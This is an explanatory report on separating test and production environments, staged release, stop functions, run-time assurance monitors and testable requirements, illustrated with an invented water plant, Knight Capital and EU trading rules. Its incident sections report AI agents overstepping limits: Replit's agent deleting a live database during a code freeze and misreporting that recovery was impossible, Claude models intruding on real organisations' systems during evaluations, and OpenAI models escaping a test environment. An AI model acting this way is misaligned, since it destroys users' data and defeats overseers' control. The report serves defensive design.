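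Copying customer records into a test environment exposes them to everyone who works there. The international guidance ISO/IEC 27002, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), recommends authorising each copy separately, masking or removing sensitive details, and deleting the copy immediately after the test. Test data can also do harm by leaking into production. In October 2011 Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery drill, and one of its trading desks was still generating price quotes from that data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

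The test environment should also have no network route to live equipment. New Zealand's GCSB, which is responsible for government information security, recommends at least three environments (development, testing and production), with strict limits on what passes between them. At the water plant, the test copy would connect to a simulated pump, on a network that has no address for the real one.

No one should be able to deploy software (move it into production) alone. Under ISO/IEC 27002, nobody should be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. NIST's stricter control, CM-5(4), requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to the components an organisation selects. An AI agent that writes code is in effect a developer, so it shouldn't hold the credential needed to deploy that code.

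In other respects, the test environment should match production as closely as possible, or the tests will be unreliable. But every difference that makes testing safer is also something the tests can't cover. For example, a simulated pump won't jam unless somebody has programmed it to. A close copy is also easy to mistake for the original, so the guidance recommends labelling each environment on screen.

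### What the rules require

ISO/IEC 27001, the standard against which auditors certify organisations, covers the subject in one sentence, control 8.31: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured" (quoted in Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*). Under the companion guidance, each organisation works out how much separation it needs, so one that uses separate buildings and one that uses two virtual machines on a single computer could hold the same certificate.

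NIST's control CM-4(1) requires organisations to analyse changes "in a separate test environment before implementation in an operational environment". They must look for security and privacy problems caused by flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility or malice. The separation can be physical or logical, but tests must not affect the live system, and live information must not leak into the test environment. myctrl.tools' *Separate Test Environments* lists the control in NIST's high-impact set, so a federal agency could run a less critical system without it.

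For automated trading in the EU, Article 7 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to test their algorithms in an environment "separated from its production environment" and used specifically for testing and development. Production includes databases, market data and risk controls under the regulation, so a firm that tested on separate servers but wrote to its live database would break the rule. A firm may use a vendor's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

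Article 5 requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update of an algorithm that leads to trades. The firm must also record what each material change was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. Article 8, on "controlled deployment", requires the firm, before it deploys an algorithm, to set limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions the strategy may hold and the number of trading venues. The article doesn't specify how low these limits must be or require the firm to raise them in steps, so a firm could comply and still go from testing to full-scale trading in one day.

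### Replit's shared database

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, head of the software community SaaStr, was building on Replit. Replit is a service whose agent writes and runs apps for its users. The Stack quotes Lemkin's complaint that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin's only safeguard against the agent's experiments affecting his live data was therefore his instruction to leave things alone. As with Summer Yue's emails and PocketOS's database, nothing outside the agent enforced the instruction.

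Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself after the agent told him he couldn't. The app was a demonstration, but it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. If he had believed the agent, the data loss could have been permanent. Someone who needs to know whether a backup exists should check the backup system, because an agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on how to repair it.

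Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion of the live database should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. New apps then started with an empty production database, and developers moved changes into it by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

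The current rules in Replit's *Development and production* prevent the agent from modifying the production database. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent deletes a column during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live data in that column could still disappear. With the separation, the deletion doesn't reach live data until a person decides to publish, which is a large improvement over immediate deletion if the user can see what publishing will delete.

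### Anthropic's open test environment

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during such tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Neither company knew the machines were connected. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

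Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. The Claude models already had an open connection, so they did not have to exploit a flaw. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January, which made it the earliest known incident, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

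The prompt may have made matters worse, because its incorrect description of the connection gave the models a reason to treat any real system they came across as part of the exercise. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of one test with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 largely carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accurate prompt would therefore not have been a dependable safeguard. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

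Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment and monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that may be false. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since an agent that can't complete its task inside the environment is more likely to look outside it.

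Checking the configuration is much more efficient than looking for damage afterwards. In its first review, Anthropic found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. A tester who tried to open an outside web page from the test machine could have found the problem before the first run. Before each series of tests at the water plant, staff could disconnect the real pump, try to send it a command from the test copy, and go ahead only if no command arrived.

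### Four stages of release

Software that has passed its tests still has to work under real conditions. ISO/IEC 27002 allows for "controlled rollouts" to a small group of live users or servers. The table shows a longer sequence of release stages that the water plant might use. Both the plant and the criteria are invented.

| Stage | What the software does | Advance if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
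| Offline tests | Proposes doses for recorded and simulated readings | It handles every test case safely, including broken sensors | It proposes a harmful dose |
| Shadow running | Proposes doses for live readings, while operators set the real dose as before | It makes no harmful proposals in 125 days | It makes a harmful proposal or misses an hour |
| Small live share | Proposes doses for one pump, and an operator approves each one | The independent monitor never has to step in during 90 days | The monitor steps in, or operators refuse more than an agreed share |
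| Wider use | Serves one more pump at a time | Each pump meets the same test | Any pump fails it |

Staff should write down the criteria for passing each stage before it begins. After four months of shadow running, a team that wants to finish can easily explain away one bad proposal as a sensor problem.

Offline tests are the cheapest way to find frequent faults. The plant's software makes about ten harmful proposals a year, so engineers who replayed ten years of sensor records could expect to find about 100. They can also simulate events the records may lack, such as two sensors failing together or a flood.

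Shadow running exposes the software to live conditions, such as late readings and maintenance work its designers didn't know about, but it can't show how the software would respond to the results of its own decisions. If the software proposed slightly too little chlorine every hour, the readings would remain normal because the operators were setting the real dose. This limitation is more serious for AI agents, because their later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If an agent's first command is only recorded, its second has to work from a simulated result, so the test is only as realistic as that simulation.

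The small live share is the first stage in which the software can hurt someone. Limiting the software to one pump reduces the number of customers at risk, but a bad dose from that pump could still kill. The plant therefore has to confirm that the approval gate, the monitor and the fallback dose work before this stage begins.

Withdrawing a new version also takes preparation. The plant's operators have to keep the previous version ready to run and know that it still works with the current sensors and data. Some organisations maintain two identical production environments, with only one live, so that they can switch back quickly. Switching back doesn't undo changes that the new version has already made to shared records.

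### What shadow running can prove

Suppose that each proposal has the same probability *p* of being harmful and that the proposals are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful proposals in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

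The water plant's software makes one decision an hour, or 3,000 in 125 days. If none is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The software makes 8,760 decisions a year, so this bound still allows almost nine harmful ones a year. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.01 a year, the plant would need about 2.6 million decisions without a harmful one, which would take 300 years.

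The software doesn't need to achieve 0.01 a year by itself, because the other safeguards also reduce the risk. In the plant's risk calculation, safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of 1,000 are enough if the software makes no more than ten harmful proposals a year. About 110 days of shadow running without a harmful proposal would support that figure. Shadow running can therefore check this assumption, but it can't justify removing the safeguards.

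Software that really made ten harmful proposals a year would probably fail the 125-day test. It would make three or four in that time on average, and would have only about a 3% chance of making none. Each one that appears raises the upper bound:

| Harmful proposals in 3,000 | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 23 |

If engineers fix the fault behind a harmful proposal, they have to restart the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested a different version. They would be misleading themselves if they dropped the failure and kept the successes.

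The bound also depends on the staff who examine the records recognising harmful proposals. If they spot only half of them, finding none is consistent with up to about 17.5 harmful proposals a year, instead of almost nine. Comparing each proposal with later laboratory results would be more reliable than asking an operator whether it looks reasonable.

Consecutive hours are rarely independent, since the water at 3 p.m. is much like the water at 2 p.m. If conditions change from day to day rather than hour to hour, the plant has 125 independent trials, not 3,000. The upper bound rises to almost nine bad days a year, and each bad day could include 24 harmful doses. A trial from January to May also doesn't test how the system handles summer algae or autumn storms.

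Experience from other sources can shorten the wait. Ten plant-years of evidence from ten similar plants running the same version for a year would, with a clean record, lower the bound to 0.3 a year for each plant. Replaying ten years of records could give the same figure, provided the developers hadn't used those records to build or adjust the software. The plant would still need its safeguards to reduce the risk by a factor of 30.

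### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange retail-investor programme that began on 1 August 2012. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to orders) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally stopped sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop, and didn't retest it. This did no harm as long as no order carried the flag.

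From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have.

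Starting at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails warning of the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's attempt to withdraw the new code made things worse. While the faulty server was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old version had been safe the day before only because no orders carried the flag.

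Knight had installed the code in stages over successive days, but the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so none of those stages could test the code with real orders from it. All eight servers began handling those orders on the same morning. If Knight had sent the first few orders through one server at a time and compared the orders going in with those coming out, it could have found the fault at a small fraction of the cost.

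The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the failure. An automatic comparison of the files on all eight servers would have been better, because a second technician working from the same incomplete list might have missed the same server. The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier incidents. After the 2011 loss, for example, the firm added a check for test data but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders more generally. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule requires automatic trading limits, which Knight had not connected to its order system.

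### Whether change boards prevent failures

After a failure like Knight's, managers often want stricter approval of new releases. Many organisations already use a change-approval board, a committee outside the development team that decides which changes may go into production. Such a board might have asked Knight for a better plan, but it would not have seen the missed server, because the mistake happened after the stage when a board gives approval.

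According to *Streamlining change approval* by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, approval by an outside board or senior manager slows delivery, and there is no evidence that it reduces the share of changes that fail. DORA's explanation is that teams facing a slow process save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. DORA recommends review by colleagues, automatic testing and extra scrutiny of high-risk changes.

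Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found a similar pattern in financial firms. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes that the regulator examined from 2019, and some had never rejected one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Firms attributed this to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up, which fits DORA's explanation. The approval rate is weaker evidence, because a team that expects questions may fix or abandon a poor proposal before the board sees it.

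In the FCA's review, failed changes accounted for a quarter of the high-severity incidents, and firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. The review therefore doesn't suggest that firms should relax their controls. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* suggests that more consistent, repeatable processes could reduce the burden of checking and increase confidence in the result. Strong governance can include a board, but it can also mean good tests and a clear record of who approved what.

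DORA's finding has limits as evidence about high-stakes systems. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) explains that the research relies on surveys. These can show that boards and failure rates are unrelated, but not what effect boards have. Organisations may create boards because their changes keep failing, which would hide any benefit. The failure rate also counts all failures equally, however severe. If a firm makes 1,000 changes a year and 100 fail, a board that prevented one disaster like Knight's would reduce the rate only from 10% to 9.9%, which a survey would be very unlikely to detect.

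The finding also applies to software releases, not to the individual actions software takes. A team can often reverse a faulty release, but it cannot reverse a dose that customers have drunk. An operator at an approval gate judges one dose using current readings, whereas a board judges a complicated change that its members may not understand. DORA's results therefore give little reason to remove the gate, though they do support the broader concern that approval achieves little when the approvers lack the right information.

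For new versions of the dosing software, the plant could follow most of DORA's advice. A colleague who knows the code would review every change, and automatic tests would run each time. A safety engineer from outside the team would also examine any change to the dose calculation or the gate. This is slower, but a plant that releases two versions a year can usually wait an extra week. Urgent fixes are the exception. With ten harmful proposals a year, there is about a one-in-five chance that another will reach the operator during each week a complete fix waits for approval. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies, which would give staff less reason to bypass it.

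## Stopping, overriding and automatic limits

Even if the water plant tests and releases its dosing software carefully, a bad dose may reach the pump and have to be stopped. Stopping can mean refusing a single action, pausing the software, taking over by hand or moving the equipment to a safe state. Only the last two will end a bad dose that is already running.

### Four ways to stop

| Function | Who or what triggers it | How fast it must work | What must still work if the main software fails |
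|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | A fixed limit or a person at the approval gate | Before the action takes effect | The enforcement point and its limits |
| Pausing the software | An operator, or a limit on repeated actions | Before the next harmful action | A switch that cuts off the software's commands |
| Taking over by hand | An operator, often after an alarm | Soon enough for the person's correction to take effect before harm | Separate readings, direct controls and a trained person |
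| Moving to a safe state | An independent monitor or an operator | Soon enough for the safe state to take effect before harm | The monitor, the backup control and their power supply |

An operator who takes over can set a better dose by hand, while switching to the safe state starts a fixed fallback dose. If the plant's only emergency button paused the software, pressing it during an overdose would let the overdose continue.

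The last column matters because a stop often has to work after the software has failed. A message asking the software to stop is useless if the software has crashed or, like Summer Yue's email agent, keeps running anyway. The button should instead cut the software's connection to the pump.

### When there is no time to ask

NASA requires safety-critical software to be able to put the system into a safe state. It advises engineers to define the safe states early in the design, keep limited functions running where feasible, and test every path into those states. They also have to show that the response will finish in time, and provide a fail-safe for faults that the software can't diagnose quickly enough. At the water plant, a monitor that can't tell a broken sensor from a real overdose should start the fallback dose before diagnosing the problem.

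NASA's *HR-39* requires crewed spacecraft to perform a function without human help if losing that function would be catastrophic. The radio link to Earth may fail and the crew may be incapacitated, so the spacecraft must be able to make itself safe on its own.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. These alerts could have helped an inattentive pilot, but the student was unconscious and couldn't respond. An automatic system, installed on the jets less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less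 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A chlorine overdose develops much more slowly, but a lone operator on the night shift can also fall ill, so the plant needs a fallback that starts without anyone's approval.

### Limits on trading software

Trading software can act too fast for even attentive people to stop it. The European Commission's rules for automated trading require firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds. Knight Capital's faulty software in 2012 was fast enough to make more than 7,000 trades in that time. Firms therefore also need limits that block an order before it reaches the market.

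In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be erroneous (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). With limited exceptions, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of them, so a customer whose algorithm keeps hitting a limit can't raise it themselves.

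Software can send thousands of orders that are each just small enough to pass a limit on single orders, so the European rules combine several kinds of limit. Firms must block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and cap the number of messages they send. They must also count how often an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

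Legitimate trades sometimes hit these limits, so firms need a way to make exceptions. In the EU, an exception must be temporary, apply to a specific trade and arise from exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends training traders on when to release orders held by a "soft block". It also recommends reviewing the automatic controls that return a temporarily raised credit limit to normal. Without these controls, the higher limit could stay in place for years.

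European firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one faulty program's orders and leave the rest. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to immediately withdraw all or any subset of the orders, though a firm doesn't need one button connected to every system.

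The firm's own systems may fail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) therefore requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. This protects against a computer crash at the firm, provided somebody there notices and can still contact the venue.

### A simple backup for complex software

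A fixed limit can tell whether one dose or order is too large, but danger can also build up through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Run-time assurance deals with this by watching the state of the whole system while it operates. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers proposed in 1998. It works as follows:

1. A complex controller runs the system. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe.
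2. A monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the system safe if it took over.
3. While the answer is yes, the complex controller stays in charge.
4. Before the answer becomes no, the monitor switches control to the backup.
5. The backup brings the system back to safe conditions. The monitor may then return control to the complex controller.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking system could stop it in time. Engineers call a state "recoverable" if the backup can keep the system within its limits from that point on.

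*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to do this check. The monitor calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over for good. If any possible result breaks a limit, the complex controller isn't allowed to run for that interval. The dosing software's interval is an hour, and a bad dose does harm in 60 minutes, so the monitor would have to do this calculation before each dose begins. It could also check the water more often and switch to the backup partway through the hour.

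### When the monitor has to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to leave a margin based on how fast the system can change and how often the monitor checks it. For an overdose at the water plant, the condition is:

Switching level = dangerous level − fastest rise per minute × (minutes between checks + minutes until the fallback stops the rise + safety margin in minutes)

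Suppose the water normally contains 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre and becomes dangerous at 5.0. The worst dose the pump can deliver raises the level by 0.05 a minute, so the water would become dangerous after 60 minutes. The monitor checks every 5 minutes, the level keeps rising for up to 20 minutes after the fallback dose begins, and the engineers add a margin of 10 minutes. The monitor must switch to the fallback dose at 5.0 − 0.05 × (5 + 20 + 10), or 3.25 milligrams per litre. A separate alarm sounds at 2.5.

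| Time | Chlorine (mg/L) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 2.0 | The bad dose begins |
| 2:10 | 2.5 | The level reaches the alarm point |
| 2:25 | 3.25 | The level reaches the switching point |
| 2:30 | 3.5 | The monitor switches, if it had only just missed the switching point at its last check |
| 2:50 | 4.5 | The level peaks and begins to fall |
| 3:00 | 5.0 | Harm would have begun without the switch |

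The operator has 15 minutes between the alarm and the automatic switch. Under the response-time rules for control rooms, that is just enough time to diagnose a problem in a complex process and correct the dose. If the fallback needed 30 minutes to stop the rise instead of 20, the switching level would fall to 2.75 and the operator would have only 5 minutes. The plant would then have to rely on the monitor alone.

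Pump size matters even more. A pump that could raise the level twice as fast would lower the switching point to 1.5, which is below the normal level, so the monitor would never let the dosing software run. A smaller pump therefore makes a working monitor possible. The plant also needs a similar calculation for doses that are too low.

The monitor shouldn't hand control back to the software as soon as the level drops below 3.25. If the software then repeated its bad dose, control could switch back and forth every few minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that such switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. The usual remedy is a "dwell time", a minimum period under the backup controller that lets the system settle. The water plant could also require an engineer to find the fault before the software restarts.

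### The aircraft standard and its limits

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard offers the design as an alternative way to make software acceptable when conventional methods can't certify it, as with some machine learning. The committee wrote the standard with drones in mind but allows its use on crewed aircraft and ground systems.

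*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, explains two of the standard's main requirements. First, the monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex software's function requires, which is the strictest level if a failure of that function could be catastrophic. Second, the designers must find a suitable monitor and backup for every condition in which the complex software will operate. If either is missing, they must build one or keep the software out of those conditions.

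The water plant's fixed fallback dose could easily fail the second condition, because a dose that suits ordinary river water may be too weak for floodwater. The plant could add a second, stronger fallback for floods, or stop using the dosing software when the river rises.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a comparison of the two editions, shows that the first edition of the standard also counted the delay in processing sensor readings. If the chlorine sensor reported five minutes late, the plant's switching level would have to fall from 3.25 to 3.0.

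Run-time assurance moves the hardest safety work from the complex software to a much smaller set of parts. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it after each update. They don't regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. The original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller, so the plant would still have to protect the monitor and the backup from shared faults.

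Recent work suggests that the monitor needs little computing power. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested a Simplex design in simulations and on a real robot following a path. The design kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle.

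Deciding where the boundary lies is harder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary in many dimensions and check it in real time. If engineers draw the boundary too loosely, the backup takes over too late, and if they draw it too tightly, the complex software rarely runs. The water plant is an easy case because it has one main quantity and known limits on how fast that quantity can change. No such equation exists for an AI agent that edits databases and sends email. Its owner can still ask whether a tested data backup could restore the data, but a backup can't make a sent email secret again.

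### Control of AI systems and the AI Act's stop button

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary technical specification, sets two conditions for controlling an AI system from outside. The system must show its state to the controller, which may be a person or another machine, and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that can't receive or act on instructions is in an "out of control state", whatever the cause.

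TS 8200 also treats uncertain states as unsafe. If the water plant's monitor loses its chlorine reading, it should therefore respond as it would to an unsafe reading, rather than rely on the last safe one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", so a button that merely freezes the dosing software would not be enough.

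The article sets no time limit for the system to halt, and it concerns stops that people trigger. An AI system with an excellent stop button could still need an automatic monitor for dangers that develop faster than anyone can reach the button.

### When stopping causes harm

Stopping a system can create a new hazard, as switching off the chlorine pump would. A trading firm that cancels every order may be left holding shares it was about to sell. European trading rules therefore require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to test their arrangements every year. ESMA suggests gradual procedures for the same reason.

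Stopping software halfway through a task can also leave its records inconsistent. If a payment agent has taken $10,000 from one account but not yet added it to another, the money is in neither. TS 8200 defines an "atomic operation" as one that the system either performs completely or doesn't perform at all. Designers can build payments this way, so that a stop never leaves a transfer half done. A longer task, such as moving a company's files to a new provider, needs planned stopping points.

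Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. The kill functionality cancels only unexecuted orders, so a firm still owns whatever its faulty algorithm has bought. Once overdosed water has left the plant, staff can close valves, flush the pipes and warn customers, but they need to have prepared those steps.

False stops are a less obvious problem. A monitor that checks the water every 5 minutes makes 105,120 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 wrongly triggered the fallback, the plant would have more than ten false stops a year, about as many as the harmful doses its software proposes. The first edition of ASTM F3269 warned that false triggers undermine users' confidence, and operators who lose confidence in a monitor may disconnect it. Requiring two high readings in a row would prevent many false stops, but it would delay the fallback by 5 minutes and lower the switching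 level to 3.0.

### Takeover times and fading skills

A person who takes over has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. When prompted without an emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and a car at that speed travels about 800 metres in the longest of those times. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 for those who had been reading.

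People probably react faster in an emergency, but they may also react badly. The wide range of reaction times matters more to a designer than the median, because a system that allowed only the median time would give half its drivers too little time. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as slowing to a stop, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. Similarly, the water plant's monitor sounds an alarm at 2.5 and switches at 3.25 whether or not anybody has responded.

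The handover itself can go wrong. TS 8200 divides it into one controller giving up control and another taking it, and warns of uncertainty in both steps. An operator might set a new dose by hand without realising that the software is still connected and will replace it on the hour. The control panel should therefore show whether the operator or the software controls the pump, and the software should be disconnected automatically when the operator takes over.

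Operators also lose skills they no longer use. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

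If the same is true at the water plant, an operator will remember how to set the pump but may struggle to work out the right dose for unusually dirty water. Short drills on the controls would not reveal this problem. Instead, the operators could set every dose themselves for one shift a month, using the raw sensor readings. The monitor and the fallback should stay on during those shifts, since an out-of-practice operator can choose a harmful dose too.

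## Writing the requirements and proving they are met

The water plant's controls protect its customers only if the supplier builds them properly and the staff can tell whether they work. A testable requirement names a hazard, a condition, a required behaviour, a time limit and a method of verification. If the contract says only that "a human shall oversee the system", an operator who sits at the screen without watching it would arguably comply, and no test could prove otherwise.

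### Turning a vague clause into a test

The clause about human oversight could become:

| Part | Wording for the water plant |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A harmful chlorine dose reaches customers |
| Condition | The dosing software proposes a new dose |
| Behaviour | The pump keeps its current dose until an authorised operator approves the new one, and switches to the fallback dose if nobody answers |
| Time limit | The fallback dose starts no later than 30 minutes after the proposal |
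| Verification | Testers disconnect the approvers' screens, submit ten proposals and time each switch |

A supplier could fail this test. But the requirement doesn't cover the quality of the operator's judgment, so the plant needs a separate requirement for that.

*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA), gives unclear, incorrect or missing requirements as the main cause of software defects. To find missing requirements, it suggests that analysts ask what happens if each function is unavailable, malfunctions, runs out of sequence or runs at the wrong time. The approval gate needs a separate requirement for each of the resulting failures: nobody can approve, the gate passes a different dose from the approved one, an old approval replaces a newer dose, or the approval comes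 too late.

Under NASA's *SWE-023*, requirements must cover what the software must do and must not do. If the tests covered only what the software must not do, a gate that blocked every dose, including urgent changes, would pass.

A requirement with a time limit should state which event starts the clock and which physical result stops it. If a supplier promises to "respond within 30 minutes", the clock might start at the bad dose or at the alarm, and the response might be only a message on a screen.

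The Department of Defense advises engineers to specify what an autonomous system should achieve rather than how, because people tend to write existing human practice into the requirements. If operators used to check the water every four hours, a specification might copy that interval even though a monitor can check every five minutes.

### A short specification

These eight requirements use the invented plant's figures:

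| No. | Hazard addressed | Requirement | Test | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval | An unapproved dose reaches the pump | The pump must reject any dose from the software without a matching, unexpired and unused approval | Send doses with missing, altered, expired and reused approvals | Each command and the pump's setting afterwards |
| 2. Approval | An unsafe old dose continues because nobody answers | The fallback dose must start no later than 30 minutes after an unanswered proposal | Cut the link to the reviewers | Times of the proposal, the cut and the switch |
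| 3. Approval | An operator approves a harmful dose | Operators must miss fewer than one harmful proposal in ten | Send known-bad proposals | Each proposal, answer and response time |
| 4. Access | The software bypasses or disables a safeguard | The software's account must allow only reading named sensors and past doses, and sending proposals to the gate | Try forbidden actions with the software's credentials | Each attempt and result, and the account's rights |
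| 5. Isolation | A computer fault stops the monitor | The monitor must check the water every 5 minutes, whatever the dosing computer does | Overload, freeze and unplug the dosing computer | The times of the monitor's checks |
| 6. Release | A new version makes frequent harmful proposals | No version may propose live doses before it completes 125 days of shadow running without a harmful proposal | Try to install a version without that record | Trial results and the version on each server |
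| 7. Stopping | An overdose is under way | The fallback dose must start within 5 minutes of chlorine reaching 3.25 mg/L, and the level must stop rising within 20 more | Feed the monitor rising readings and time the switch | Readings, times and pump flow |
| 8. Stopping | The software ignores orders to stop | The emergency button must disconnect the software and start the fallback dose within 5 seconds | Freeze the software and press the button | A timed record of the pump's flow |

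The plant would need a version of requirement 7 for doses that are too low. It would also have to define "harmful", or the supplier and the staff could disagree about whether a trial had failed.

Testing does not suit every requirement. JS-SSA lists four methods of verification: inspecting the item, analysing it with data or simulations, demonstrating it, and testing it under controlled conditions. The overall limit of 0.01 harms a year needs analysis, because checking it by observing the plant would take centuries.

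### Tracing each hazard to a test

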